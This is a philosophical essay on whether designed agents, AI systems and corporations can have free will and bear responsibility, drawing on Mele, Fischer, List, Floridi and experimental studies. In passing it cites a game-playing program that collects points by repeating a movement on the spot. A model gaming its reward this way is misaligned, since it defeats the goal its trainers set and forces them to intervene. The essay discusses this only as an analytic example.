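### What Diana knows, wants and does

Diana knows what Ernie will do, and she created him so that he would do it. Most builders know less, and many want something less specific, so we need to find out which feature of the case makes Ernie seem unfree.

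Suppose Diana only wants Mary to have a healthy child. She foresees that the child, Ernie, will give his house to his sister, but she doesn't care whether he does. Ernie's life is still the same in every detail. Foreknowledge by itself doesn't force anybody to do anything, so if Ernie seems freer in this version, it must be because Diana no longer wants him to give the house away. Fischer argues that her wishes can't matter. He imagines a Diana who creates exactly the same Ernie by accident, and finds it "completely obscure" why her involvement should make any difference to Ernie.

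Gudmunsen agrees that intentions are irrelevant but draws the opposite conclusion. In his variation, Diana foresees that carrying the zygote will give *Mary* a new value, which she will act on twenty years later. Diana doesn't want this, but she knowingly causes it, and Gudmunsen says she has manipulated Mary. This seems right, but Mary was already a grown woman with values of her own, so she is more like Beth than Ernie. The case doesn't show that it is manipulative to create someone while foreseeing what they will do.

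Now suppose that Diana wants the sister to have the house but can't calculate the future. She picks a zygote from a generous family. Half of the people who grow from such zygotes would give the house away, and Ernie does. Diana gets what she wanted, but hardly anybody would say that she took the choice away from Ernie. Many parents are in her position, such as those who buy their daughter a toy stethoscope because they would like her to be a doctor.

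Finally, suppose that Diana watches Ernie and adjusts his neurons whenever he starts to lean towards keeping the house. If an adjustment settles the matter, the decision is hers, as when somebody aims a magnetic field at a voter's brain. But if she never has to intervene, her watching has had no influence on what he did. Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that a person can be responsible for an act even though someone stood ready to stop him doing anything else.

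So Diana's wanting the gift does little by itself to make Ernie unfree. The original case is more disturbing because her knowledge lets her get what she wants whatever else happens. If Mary had been going to raise her son to be selfish, Diana would have foreseen it and designed a zygote that would grow into a more generous person.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have a theory that identifies this feature. As Gudmunsen explains it, an act's *causal source* is the earlier cause on which it depends most reliably across different circumstances. When a woman decides to go home, her decision is normally the source, because in a wide range of circumstances she would go home if she decided to and stay if she didn't. If a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the source is the kidnapper. Deery and Nahmias say that an agent acts freely only if the source is in the agent. Diana's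 plan is, on their theory, the source of Ernie's gift. This gives them a soft-line reply, since most people's actions don't result from such a plan.

Gudmunsen adds that an outside source takes away autonomy (the self-rule that responsibility requires) only if it is another agent's action. He has in mind cases like one by Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver crashes after hitting a pothole. We still hold the driver responsible, even if the pothole was the strongest cause of the crash. Gudmunsen concludes that almost no machine is autonomous, including any that engineers produce by the usual methods of machine learning, because its designers' actions are the source of most of what it does.

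### Three machines and their builders' purposes

The delivery robot shows why this conclusion is too hasty. On the usual school morning, any figure above about 0.13 would have sent it down the long route, so the turn did not depend very closely on the engineer's choice of 0.2. The turn also depended on the crowd. On a quieter morning the robot would have gone the other way, and the engineer, unlike Diana, would not have changed the formula to prevent that.

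Gudmunsen names designers as the source because they would adjust the design if conditions were different. A company that wanted to sell golf balls on the Moon would use a heavier material. Similarly, if the town had been hillier, the robot's company would have written another formula that kept the robot away from the school. So the company is the source of the robot's general policy of weighing travel time against crowds, but not of each turn the robot makes under it. The robot that looks up its route in a table is different because the dispatcher chose every turn herself.

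The hand-coded robot therefore has very little of its own. It compares the streets, as Deep Blue compared moves, but nothing in it represents the parents' complaints, which the company wanted to reduce.

Suppose the company behind the travel assistant writes a document saying that the assistant should put the traveller's interests first, never mislead anyone, and keep to the budget. The company then trains a model until its answers fit the document. Frank Martela says in Aalto University's press release that developers who instruct an AI to behave in a certain way also pass on their own moral convictions. That is true, but parents also pass on their convictions to their children. The company is more like the Diana who hopes for the best, because it knows what it wants but can't foresee every answer and may not get the behaviour it wanted.

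A man who isn't a student asks the assistant to book him a student ticket to a funeral because he can't afford any other fare. The document doesn't mention this kind of case. If the assistant declines but finds a slower coach that he can afford, nobody at the company chose that answer, because nobody there had thought of the question. The assistant found the answer, much as Deep Blue found its moves. If the training had included hundreds of similar funeral cases with the coach marked as the right answer, the assistant would be closer to the dispatcher's table.

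A company can also train the same model more than once. When training first begins, the model, like Ernie, has no goals to override. But suppose that after a year of service, the company retrains the assistant to favour one railway's trains. If the assistant had goals by then, this looks like what the dean did to Beth. On Fischer's view, the new preference would not be the assistant's own, although the same preference could have been its own if the company had trained it in from the start. Two assistants with identical settings would then differ in whether their choices are their own. Some people will accept this because they feel so strongly about Beth, but that feeling may be a response to the dean wronging her, and he wronged her whether or not she now works late freely.

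The third machine revises its own goals. Suppose another travel assistant starts out caring about punctuality. After 300 trips, it notices that travellers who had to get up at four in the morning were unhappy even when they arrived on time, so it starts to give some weight to sleep. The company never asked for this, but it did supply the standard the assistant used to judge the trips, which was how satisfied the travellers were. To revise that standard as well, the assistant would need another standard.

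People have the same problem. Delarivière considers someone whose craving for pizza is ruining his health. He wants to be able to control the craving, and if his efforts to control what he eats become unhealthy too, he will want to control those. This can't go on forever, and Delarivière says it doesn't need to, because we need only enough control to get what is of value. Nobody chose the standards by which they first criticised themselves, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to have chosen its own.

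It is more useful to ask which of its goals an agent can revise. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski imagines artificial people whose programmers have made them find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. They may be able to reflect on their desires, but even a determined one would be unlikely to choose another career. Chomanski thinks building them would be manipulative. An engineer could look for something similar in the travel assistant by giving it excellent reasons to drop each of its goals in turn. If a good argument gets it to give up punctuality, but no argument gets it to stop favouring the company's preferred railway, we have some reason to call that goal the company's.

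### A mechanism of the agent's own

Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza argue that an act is the agent's when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

Delarivière explains the first part with a dancer called Matilda. She doesn't have to respond to every good reason to stop dancing, and 100 euros may not be enough for her. But her responses have to form a pattern that makes sense. If she would stop for 1,000 euros, she should also stop for 2,000, and if she would stop only for exactly 92.35 euros, something would be wrong with her. The delivery robot's responses form a sensible pattern, but the robot responds to a very small range of reasons, since it considers only minutes and pedestrians.

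Delarivière decides which mechanisms are an agent's own by asking whether we can usefully separate them. If a device in somebody's brain makes her less responsive to reasons, and we can tell it apart from the rest of her brain, we should treat it as a second mechanism and not blame her for what it does. If we can't separate the parts, they make up a single agent. It doesn't matter to him how the mechanism got there.

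Suppose the company adds a filter to the travel assistant that replaces every booking with one on the company's favourite railway. The filter is clearly separate, so its bookings aren't the assistant's. But if the company trains the same preference into the network, it may be spread over millions of settings, and Delarivière's rule would then make it the assistant's own. It is strange that the company could make the preference the assistant's own by hiding it well. He describes the division as pragmatic, so the verdict may also change when somebody invents a better tool for separating the parts of a network.

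In a paper in the 2025 proceedings of AISB, a British society for AI research, Ville Kokko offers a standard that works better here. He also relies on reasons-responsiveness, but he doesn't use Fischer and Ravizza's definitions, and he treats it as a matter of degree. An addict's craving limits his freedom because it overrides his other motives despite his interests as a whole. Luther's conviction also overrode his other motives, but it did so because of its place among everything he cared about, so he acted on it freely. If the assistant books the favoured railway even when the train is late, expensive and inconvenient, the preference works like a craving, whether the company put it in a filter or in the network.

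According to Kokko, many AI systems don't get far enough for this question to arise. He gives the example of a program that is supposed to play a computer game but learns to collect points by repeating a movement on the spot. Collecting points is its only goal, so it has nothing to weigh them against. Its trainers know it was meant to finish the game, and they have to step in. Kokko says that the combination of the AI and its trainers responds to *our* reasons in such a case. In practice, then, we can tell how much of the judgment belongs to the builder by how often she has to correct the machine to keep it doing something sensible.

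Kokko's standard still can't exclude Diana's case, because she designed Ernie's values to fit together. Chomanski's servants would also pass if their programmers left out every desire that conflicts with serving. So the standard can detect a single foreign goal in an agent that mostly wants other things, but not a whole character that somebody else designed.

Gudmunsen argues that designed machines normally can't both respond well enough to moral reasons and be autonomous. He imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that decides what to do by looking at what human beings did. It responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, but only by treating their conduct as the final authority. He compares this to a blind person relying on directions. The machine can reasonably rely on people because it has no other access to what is right, but it isn't acting on its own values. He thinks systems trained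 on human feedback are in the same position, and that language models, which learn from what people have written, may be a borderline case.

The travel assistant could well be deferring to its company's document in this way. One way to find out is to give it a good argument that a rule in the document is wrong. If it understands the argument but can only reply by citing the document, it is deferring. If it can explain what the rule is for and see that the rule defeats that purpose in this case, it is relying on more than the document. People also learn morality from others, but we don't say that a woman is deferring to the grandmother who taught her to keep promises if she can now see for herself why promises matter. Gudmunsen needs a reason to think that a trained machine could never come to see for itself why a rule matters, and his examples show at most that some machines don't.

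His own solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Evolution isn't an agent, so on his account it can be the source of what they do without taking away their autonomy. Random forces wouldn't take it away either, although he doubts that anybody could produce a coherent agent at random. He accepts that Beth would still be autonomous if she had got her new values from a freak electrical field instead of from the dean's scientists. By the same reasoning, if lightning struck a computer and happened to leave exactly the settings that an engineer would have trained, the resulting assistant could be autonomous while an identical one that the engineer had trained was not. Yet the two would respond to the same reasons, and it is hard to see why the one produced by lightning has more control over what it does.

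### Self-producing wholes, and corporations

Keith Farnsworth's 2017 paper *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* sets a more demanding standard. List quotes its claim that the main obstacle for present-day robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". Immanuel Kant described living things as wholes whose parts exist for and by means of one another. A tree's roots and trunk supply the leaves with water, and the leaves make the sugar that the roots, trunk and new leaves need to grow. Farnsworth thinks an agent can determine what it does only if it is a self in this sense. In his view, it must also choose by a goal that arises within it and reflects the overall function of the whole, which for a living thing is roughly to keep itself and its kind going.

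This gives the builder a principled reason to say that the robot's goals are hers. A factory made its wheels, a mechanic replaces them, and avoiding the school helps keep the robot in existence only by keeping its owners happy. The housework robot that avoids water comes a little closer to having goals of its own, since it protects its own joints, but it still depends on the mechanic for its coating.

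However, Ernie digests his food and heals when he cuts himself, so he is a Kantian whole even though Diana made him for a purpose. The standard is also a poor guide to who controls a choice. A man who depends on a pacemaker and a dialysis machine doesn't produce everything that keeps him alive, but he can decide where to live as freely as anyone else. The woman who turned down a job in another city to stay near her mother may not have helped her own survival. Farnsworth has perhaps explained what it takes for something to have needs of its own, which is different from making its own choices.

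Corporations are a useful test of both standards because they too are artificial and were given their purpose by somebody else. People do everything that a corporation does, which suggests that it is a puppet. In *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* (2014), the philosopher Kendy Hess replied that some corporations act from their own motives and through their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, and that they act freely when they do.

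A board meeting can illustrate how a company's decision may fail to be anybody else's. Suppose that a delivery company's rules say that it closes a depot if the board finds that the depot is losing money, that the staff can move elsewhere, and that another depot can serve the customers. The three directors vote on each point separately:

| | Losing money? | Staff can move? | Customers covered? | Own view on closing |
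|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | no | yes | yes | against |
| Director 2 | yes | no | yes | against |
| Director 3 | yes | yes | no | against |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

The company closes the depot even though every director thinks it should stay open. List and Philip Pettit made cases of this kind well known. If the company is a puppet, it is hard to say who controls it. The puppet objection is right, though, about a firm whose only owner ignores the rules and does as he likes.

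The company does well on reasons-responsiveness. If new figures showed that the depot was making a profit, the votes would change and the depot would stay open. The company's own procedure produces this response, and no director's private judgment can replace it. The result is less clear on Farnsworth's standard. The company recruits new staff and pays for its buildings out of its earnings, so it can outlast everyone who works there. But its employees don't depend on it for their existence the way leaves depend on a tree. They have lives outside it and would get by if it went bankrupt. If the decision to close the depot was nevertheless the company's own, then strict self-production isn't necessary for a decision to be one's own.

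Gudmunsen's condition is harder for the company to meet, since people wrote its rules and cast every vote. The travel assistant is in one way less like a puppet, because it can book a train without its engineers' involvement, whereas the company's directors have to vote. But a company can change its purpose. Nokia began in 1865 as a wood pulp mill and ended up making mobile phones, and its founder's aim of making paper doesn't explain that change. A travel assistant that can't question whether to favour a railway has no comparable freedom, even if it finds every train by itself.

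## What people count as free will in machines: the experiments

Mele's zygote argument works only if we agree that Ernie isn't free. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a machine has free will if it appears to have it to normal observers. Both claims depend partly on how people judge such cases. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these judgments by asking people to read a short story about a human or a robot and rate the character. Most of the robots in these stories are imaginary, and the best evidence about the effect of creators' intentions comes from stories about humans.

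### Souls, bodies and choices

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle wanted to know whether people think free will comes from having a soul or from being able to choose. In their first experiment, described in a Brown University news article (2014), they recruited 197 people online and randomly assigned each a character: an ordinary human, an "akratic" human who couldn't use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The participants read about seven offences, rated how much blame the character deserved for each, and then said what the character was capable of and whether it had a soul.

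Participants generally said that the ordinary human and the akratic human both had souls, but that only the ordinary human had free will. They were emphatic that the cyborg had free will, although most denied that it had a soul. So in these judgments a human body was neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. Participants blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the akratic human and the robot least. The artificial intelligence in a human body must have come in between, so its body may have made a small difference to how much they blamed it.

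The best predictors of whether people said a character had free will were whether it could choose intentionally and whether it was free from the control of others. In a second experiment with 124 people, having a soul played only a 7 percent role in predicting free will and none in predicting blame, although 68 percent believed in souls. In *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, however, Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019) report five experiments with 1,596 people in which lacking a soul did lower ratings of free will. In their analysis, the whole effect came from people thinking that someone without a soul is less able to make conscious decisions.

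Many people would use "ability to choose" and "free will" interchangeably, so it isn't surprising that judgments of the first predict judgments of the second. The finding also doesn't show which machines people would credit with a choice, because Monroe and his colleagues used the robot in their second experiment as an example of something with neither a soul nor the ability to choose. Malle concluded that people could come to see a robot as having free will if they came to believe that it made independent, intentional choices.

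General opinions about free will seem to matter less. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that making people doubt free will has little or no effect on how they judge an immoral act, because people consider whether that particular agent could choose. An engineer who comes to believe that determinism rules out free will may still judge her colleagues as she did before.

### Robots that feel

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, told people about a robot called Sal that finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Some read that robots like Sal really feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that these robots look and act just like humans but do none of those things. People tended to say that the conscious Sal was free and responsible, whether it stole or returned the wallet, and tended not to say so of the Sal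 that wasn't conscious.

This result has a possible flaw. Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"* lists dictionary definitions of "conscious", including "deliberate; intentional". A reader who learns that a robot does not consciously deliberate may conclude that it doesn't deliberate at all. She would then have a good reason, unrelated to feelings, to deny that it has free will.

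Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, left deliberation out of their description of the robots. In their second of two studies, 278 students at Georgia State University read about future robots that behave just like people. The robots either felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or only appeared to. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with various statements. Eight concerned free will, including whether what the robots do is up to them and whether the robots or their programmers are in control.

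The students rated the conscious robots about 0.3 points higher on free will, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). They did not rate these robots as clearly more responsible, or as better at reasoning and reflecting. The result on reasoning helps answer the worry about the word "conscious". But 0.3 points is a small difference if consciousness is supposed to be essential to free will.

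Nahmias and his colleagues then examined which part of consciousness mattered. When they took account of how much emotion the students attributed to the robots, the effect of consciousness on judgments of free will fell from 0.31 to 0.003. Both basic emotions, such as fear, and those P. F. Strawson emphasised, such as guilt and indignation, made a difference. The ability to experience music or the smell of food had no significant effect of its own. The researchers' explanation is that we think of free agents as caring about what they choose, and nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing. If the travel assistant has no feelings, it doesn't care whether the traveller gets to her meeting.

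However, the researchers didn't vary emotion separately from the rest of consciousness. Some students may have decided first that the robots were free and then given them emotions to match. A more informative study would compare robots that feel fear but see no colours with robots that see colours but feel no fear.

In the study's third description, the robots had experiences that did not affect what they did. The students rated these robots much like the other conscious ones. Nahmias and his colleagues think this was probably because the idea was hard to convey. If the students did understand it, they were giving robots credit for feelings that did not help control their actions, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that free will is a kind of control.

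People attribute beliefs to machines more readily than feelings. Scientific American describes a study in which Bryce Huebner asked people about a robot that acts exactly like a human. They were willing to say it believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. People make the same distinction with corporations. If emotion matters as much as Nahmias and his colleagues think, many people would accept that a machine meets List's first condition, intentional agency, but still hesitate to say it has free will.

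### Cars and chatbots

Research on real types of AI shows a similar pattern. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, people credited AI systems with a moderate capacity to plan and act but little capacity to sense and feel.

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked people directly about freedom. In one version of his story, John sits in his autonomous car without touching the steering wheel, and Astobiza asked whether the car "acted freely". In the other, John has his hands on the wheel, and the question was about him. Astobiza reports that people attributed free will more to the human, and he concludes that the general public does not attribute it to artificial systems.

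His study had only 25 participants, far too few to support a conclusion about the public. If 5 of the 25 had said that the car acted freely, the true share among people like them could plausibly be from 9 to 39 percent. The question is also ambiguous, because someone might answer yes and mean only that nobody was steering.

The mental capacities people attribute to current language models also depend on how the models are presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched three videos about language models, less than five minutes in total, while others relied on what they already knew. All of them then rated the mental capacities of current models. Presenting the models as companions affected the ratings.

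### Knowing that something is a machine

If the builder's argument is right, people will stop attributing choices to a machine as they learn how it works. The first study by Nahmias and colleagues comes close to testing this. 324 students read about everyday incidents. Taylor gets a hand slammed in a car door, yells, and protects the hand until somebody can fix it. Ryan stands in a shop for a minute with two boxes of cereal and finally puts one back. Some students read that the characters were humans, and the rest read that they were robots that nobody could tell from humans without looking inside them, for example with an X-ray.

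The behaviour was the same, but the students attributed far less free will to the robots (*t* = −12.62, a very large difference for a study of this size). On average, the robots scored near the middle of the scale. The students knew almost nothing about how the robots worked, except that they had sophisticated computers in place of brains. Much of the difference arose before any explanation, although Weizenbaum thought that explaining a program makes it lose its magic.

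This matters for the comparison between the engineer and the passer-by, because both know that the delivery robot is a machine. If the engineer rates its free will at 2 and the passer-by rates it at 4, the gap might come from the engineer's knowledge of the formula. But if the passer-by would have rated a person on the same errand at 6, she took two points off for the robot without knowing any formula.

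Both studies also compared two ways of making a robot. Half of the students who read about robots learned that the robots changed through experience, as people do. The other half learned that somebody had programmed them in advance with everything they would need in any situation. The difference had no discernible effect on judgments of free will or on anything else the researchers measured. This is striking because a robot of the second kind is similar to Block's machine, with its list of ready-made conversations. Perhaps people don't care about the difference. Or, as the researchers suggest, they may think of all robots as programmed in advance, so that a few sentences to the contrary do little to change their minds.

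Reading that a robot is "pre-programmed" may also be very different from seeing the program. The students, like ELIZA's users, had not seen any rules, so we can learn little from these studies about a builder who can point to one.

A better experiment would have four groups. Two would watch the delivery robot take the long route, and one of these would also learn the formula and work through the sums. The other two would read about the woman who turned down a job in another city, and one of these would also read a neuroscientist's account of her brain. If learning the mechanism lowered the ratings of the robot and the woman equally, that would suggest a general reaction to mechanical explanations. If it lowered only the robot's ratings, that would suggest people thought the formula revealed something about the robot. Comparing AI engineers with the general public would be less useful, because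 doubting that machines have minds may affect whether people become engineers.

### Other people's intentions

The builder also knows what she made the machine for. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, to test whether such purposes affect how people judge an agent. The agents whose free will was in question were all human adults. Any robots in the experiments only set off a chain of events by accident.

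In one of their six stories, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan at the same table as a businessman. A tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into the businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table onto Cedric, who dies as the tourist had planned. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he jumps up and kills Cedric just as deliberately. Across the six stories, people rated the free will of the person in the businessman's position at 5.62 out of 7 in versions like the one with the pigeon, and at 2.64 in versions like the one with the tourist.

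The tourist differs from the pigeon in many ways, and the later experiments added them one at a time. The table uses the Manhattan story to describe four of these comparisons, but the figures are averages over all six stories:

| What the tourist adds | Businessman's free will with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| He foresees that the businessman will jump up | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| He also wants the businessman to jump up | 5.34 | 5.81 |
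| He also wants Cedric to die | 4.72 | 5.43 |
| He uses the drug instead of a nut | 2.78 | 5.23 |

(In the first row, the businessman only foresees Cedric's death. In the others, he intends it, so it makes sense to compare figures only within a row.)

Murray and Lombrozo ran their statistical tests on a combined score for free will, responsibility, blame and causation. On that score, foresight made no significant difference, the two intentions had modest effects, and the drug had a large one. They call the drug's effect *bypassing* because it gets around the businessman's normal ways of reasoning and forming desires, whereas the nut changes only his circumstances.

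The modest effects may not even be due to control. The businessman's intention to kill Cedric also lowered people's ratings of the tourist, who had already acted and whom the businessman couldn't have influenced. Only the experiments with bypassing showed that the manipulator's mental state affected ratings of the victim much more than the victim's mental state affected ratings of the manipulator.

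Murray and Lombrozo use this result against manipulation arguments like Pereboom's. People deny the manipulated person's responsibility only when the manipulator bypasses his reasoning, and determinism as such doesn't bypass anybody's reasoning. So manipulation differs from ordinary determinism in a relevant way. Pereboom can reply that people may have overlooked what the two cases have in common, and a difference in ratings doesn't refute that.

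The results support the earlier conclusion that Diana's foreknowledge alone does little to make Ernie unfree. But Diana did not drug an existing man or change his circumstances. Adam Feltz's 2013 test of Pereboom's four cases came closer to her case. Murray and Lombrozo report that his participants' ratings of free will differed significantly between direct manipulation, genetic programming, cultural training and ordinary determinism. Even genetic programming, however, gives an intention to a human being, and people already think human beings can be free.

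In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw measured blame, not free will, and their stories have no machines. In their first study, 78 people read about hungry workers who raid a village and kill its inhabitants after their government has destroyed the country's food supplies. Average blame for the workers was 5.32 when the government had destroyed the food by accident and 4.35 when it had wanted them to attack, though they knew nothing about the plan. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted an attack. Participants blamed the workers less for attacking the village the government intended (3.89) than for attacking a different one (4.27).

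Using several stories, Phillips and Shaw found that whether people thought the third party had *made* the others do it helped to explain the drop in blame. They found no support for the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to distribute and that a wicked government uses up more of it, because how wrongly people thought the third party had acted didn't explain the drop.

If people judge machines as they judge other people, they should say that the travel assistant is less free when it books the railway its company favours than when it finds a coach that nobody at the company had thought of. They should also distinguish between changing the assistant's instructions, which is like dropping the nut, and retraining it to want something else, which is like the pill. But these predictions come from experiments on people and may not hold for machines, since the students thought so little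 of robots that behaved exactly like humans.

### What the ratings can settle

Experiments like these describe the ordinary concept of free will and when people apply it, but they can't show that people apply it correctly. If 95 out of 100 passers-by said that the delivery robot was looking out for the children, they would still be wrong, because its formula counts pensioners.

The experiments can, however, give us reasons to distrust a judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an argument that psychology can expose unreliable moral judgments, much as we can discover that a scientific instrument is faulty. The same reasoning applies to judgments about machines. A video that presents a language model as a companion doesn't change the model, so if it changes what people believe about the model's abilities, at least some of those people were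 wrong before or after watching it.

There is a good case for letting ordinary judgments constrain a definition of free will. People had the idea before philosophers applied it to robots. List defends his three conditions partly by showing that they fit the way we already judge people, so he can't consistently ignore ordinary judgments when people say that a robot without feelings is less free. Shepherd thinks philosophers who leave consciousness out should justify dropping something so central to the ordinary view, and Nahmias and colleagues add that they should explain why most people are mistaken.

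List could explain this result. The only free agents anybody has met are people and perhaps other animals, and all of them are conscious, so nobody has had much reason to ask which of their features makes them free. Before aeroplanes, people might similarly have told a survey that anything heavier than air has to flap its wings to fly. It also isn't clear that people share a single concept of free will for a definition to match. In the first Georgia State study, students who thought the robots were conscious attributed considerably more free will to them than students who didn't, so an average near the middle of the scale partly reflects disagreement. The sample was also narrow, since most of the students were about twenty years old and they came from one American university.

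List therefore seems to need an explanation for these findings, but they seem too weak to refute him. Many people evidently think that caring about an outcome is connected to being free to choose it. To show that they are right, someone would have to identify what an assistant that feels nothing cannot do when it chooses a train.

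## What attributing free will would mean for responsibility

Suppose the delivery robot that learned from past records drives onto the pavement to get round a queue of cars, knocks a man over and breaks his wrist. The engineer then tests the robot and finds that it was pursuing a goal, that it compared the pavement with other options, and that it would have waited behind the cars if its goal had been different. By List's three conditions, the robot drove onto the pavement of its own free will, but that does not yet settle who is to blame for the man's injury.

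The other tests would help even less in deciding whether to hold the robot responsible. Passing the Lovelace Test would show only that the robot's designer can't explain what it did. A smartphone's operating system passes Lloyd's test, but people don't hold operating systems morally responsible.

"Responsible" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back at who was at fault and who deserves punishment from looking forward to what somebody ought to do in future. The company may owe the man money even if nobody there did anything blameworthy, and the engineer may have a duty to fix the robot even if the accident wasn't her fault.

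### The ape and its keeper

List treats free will as a descriptive notion and moral responsibility as a normative one, because responsibility concerns what we can fairly hold against somebody. To be morally responsible, an agent needs both free will and moral cognition, the capacity to think in moral terms. List finds it plausible that great apes have free will, since they too have goals, options and control. But apes and other animals largely lack moral cognition, so they can't bear moral responsibility.

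If a robot has free will but no moral cognition, its free will does not excuse its builder. The builder is in the same position as a zookeeper who leaves a gate unlocked, letting out a chimpanzee that bites a visitor. If List is right, the chimpanzee may have bitten the visitor of its own free will. The keeper is still not excused, since the zoo put a lock on the gate because chimpanzees do things like that.

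Crediting a machine with free will does not by itself reduce what its builder has to answer for. A three-year-old can already choose, yet his parents answer for his thefts. They stop when he grows up because he then understands what is wrong with stealing and can answer for it himself.

List thinks that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, if engineers succeed in building artificial moral agents. Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms that feel nothing can't be moral agents. In her view, they lack the understanding that morality requires, and their lack of sentience is the main reason they can be neither autonomous nor accountable. List holds that a being without experiences could choose freely, but he could agree that it would never be responsible if moral cognition turned out to depend on feeling. He and Véliz would still disagree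 about whether it was autonomous.

It is unclear how much a being must be able to feel in order to understand morality. The robot might know that a broken wrist makes people cry out and keeps them off work for six weeks, and it might try hard to avoid breaking one. Véliz would say that it still doesn't grasp why the injury matters. A person born unable to feel pain can understand that it is wrong to hurt others, so understanding a particular harm doesn't require having felt it. But she has felt grief and fear, so her case doesn't show that something could understand harm without ever having felt anything.

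### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate moral agency from responsibility in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count an agent as a moral agent if it can perform actions for good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

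They then treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The robot's company might decide, for example, that the robot must never pass within a metre of anyone at more than five kilometres an hour. A robot that breaks the limit once in 10,000 trips would then be as evil as one that breaks it every morning. The company could avoid this result by setting the threshold for the rate of violations instead.

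This approach lets people judge and correct a machine without first settling whether it has a mind. A trainer praises a rescue dog that finds a buried child, and retrains one that bites the child, without thinking that either dog is morally responsible. Similarly, the company can say that the robot did something bad and take it off the road. But the man with the broken wrist will still ask who is to blame, and he can't settle that just by knowing that the robot was the source of the harm.

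List notes that Floridi and Sanders reserve free will for beings with special internal states, which only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. But they also say that the artificial agents they have in mind "could have acted differently had they chosen differently". List sees some common ground, since he would call much the same capacity free will.

The builder may object that the robot isn't an agent at all. Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it, and the builder's level is unusually detailed. The computer scientist Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes represented a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss he removed the beads he had drawn, after a win or a draw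 he added more of the same colours, and in time the machine stopped losing.

The player counts as adaptive to somebody who watches only the games and sees its strategy change, but not to somebody who also sees the beads and the instructions and finds one fixed procedure applied to boxes whose contents change. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot could be a moral agent for the passer-by but not for the engineer. The engineer still can't use this to dismiss the man's complaint, because she has to think about streets and pedestrians when she decides whether the robot is fit to go out tomorrow. At that level, she can see it adapt as well as anybody else can.

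### Whether blame would do any good

Delarivière is a utilitarian about responsibility. He thinks a community has various *moral strategies* for bringing about good consequences. It can destroy a dangerous thing, isolate it, punish it or reward it, and it should use whichever strategy works with the least harm and trouble. With people, the best strategy is usually to give them an obligation, explain the reason for it, and blame them if they ignore it. He calls this the *responsibility strategy* and thinks we are justified in using it on any agent that can respond to it.

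Holding people responsible works so well because one reason can affect many of their actions. If somebody tells a courier that blind people use the pavement, he will probably stop cycling on it and may also stop leaving parcels there. An engineer who wants both changes in a conventional robot has to program each one. Delarivière agrees that if a software update would stop an android from murdering people, installing it would be effective. But he says this isn't quite holding the android responsible, which would require giving it a reason that it could recognise and then apply for itself.

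A travel assistant built on a language model is a better candidate for blame than Deep Blue, which nobody could reason with. Suppose an engineer tells the assistant that it shouldn't have booked a woman on crutches onto a journey with only four minutes to change trains, and explains why. If it later asks a man with two small children how long he needs between trains, it has responded to the reason. If it allows more time only for people on crutches, it has only stored an instruction. If it apologises and then books the next woman on crutches onto the same two trains, blaming it is pointless.

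This view seems to excuse people whom blame can no longer change, such as a dying man who confesses to an old murder. But Delarivière includes the ability to respond to the *prospect* of blame, which the man had when he committed the murder. The view also might seem to justify blaming an innocent person if that improves people's behavior. For example, if the company publicly blamed a junior tester for the broken wrist, all its engineers could become more careful. But Delarivière first requires that the person was a proper cause of what happened, and the tester wasn't.

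Delarivière can blame the builder as well as the machine, as with Oswald and the friend who gave him the gun. But people further back in the chain of causes are usually less responsible, because distant consequences are hard to anticipate. The engineer who trained the robot last spring could have expected it to meet a traffic jam, while the professor who taught her to program 20 years ago could not have.

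### Who set the task and who can stop it

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) focuses on whose task the machine is carrying out. He credits self-driving cars with a fairly advanced kind of agency because they pursue goals using representations of their surroundings, follow traffic rules, and defer to people who can stop or correct them. But they can't understand criticism of their actions, defend those actions, or change them in response, and he thinks responsibility requires these abilities.

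Nyholm compares a self-driving car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are acting together, even though she does most of the raking. Now suppose an adult takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and is ready to give orders. We hold the adult responsible because he started the robbery and directed it. Nyholm thinks the people who set a robot's goals and supervise it are in a similar position.

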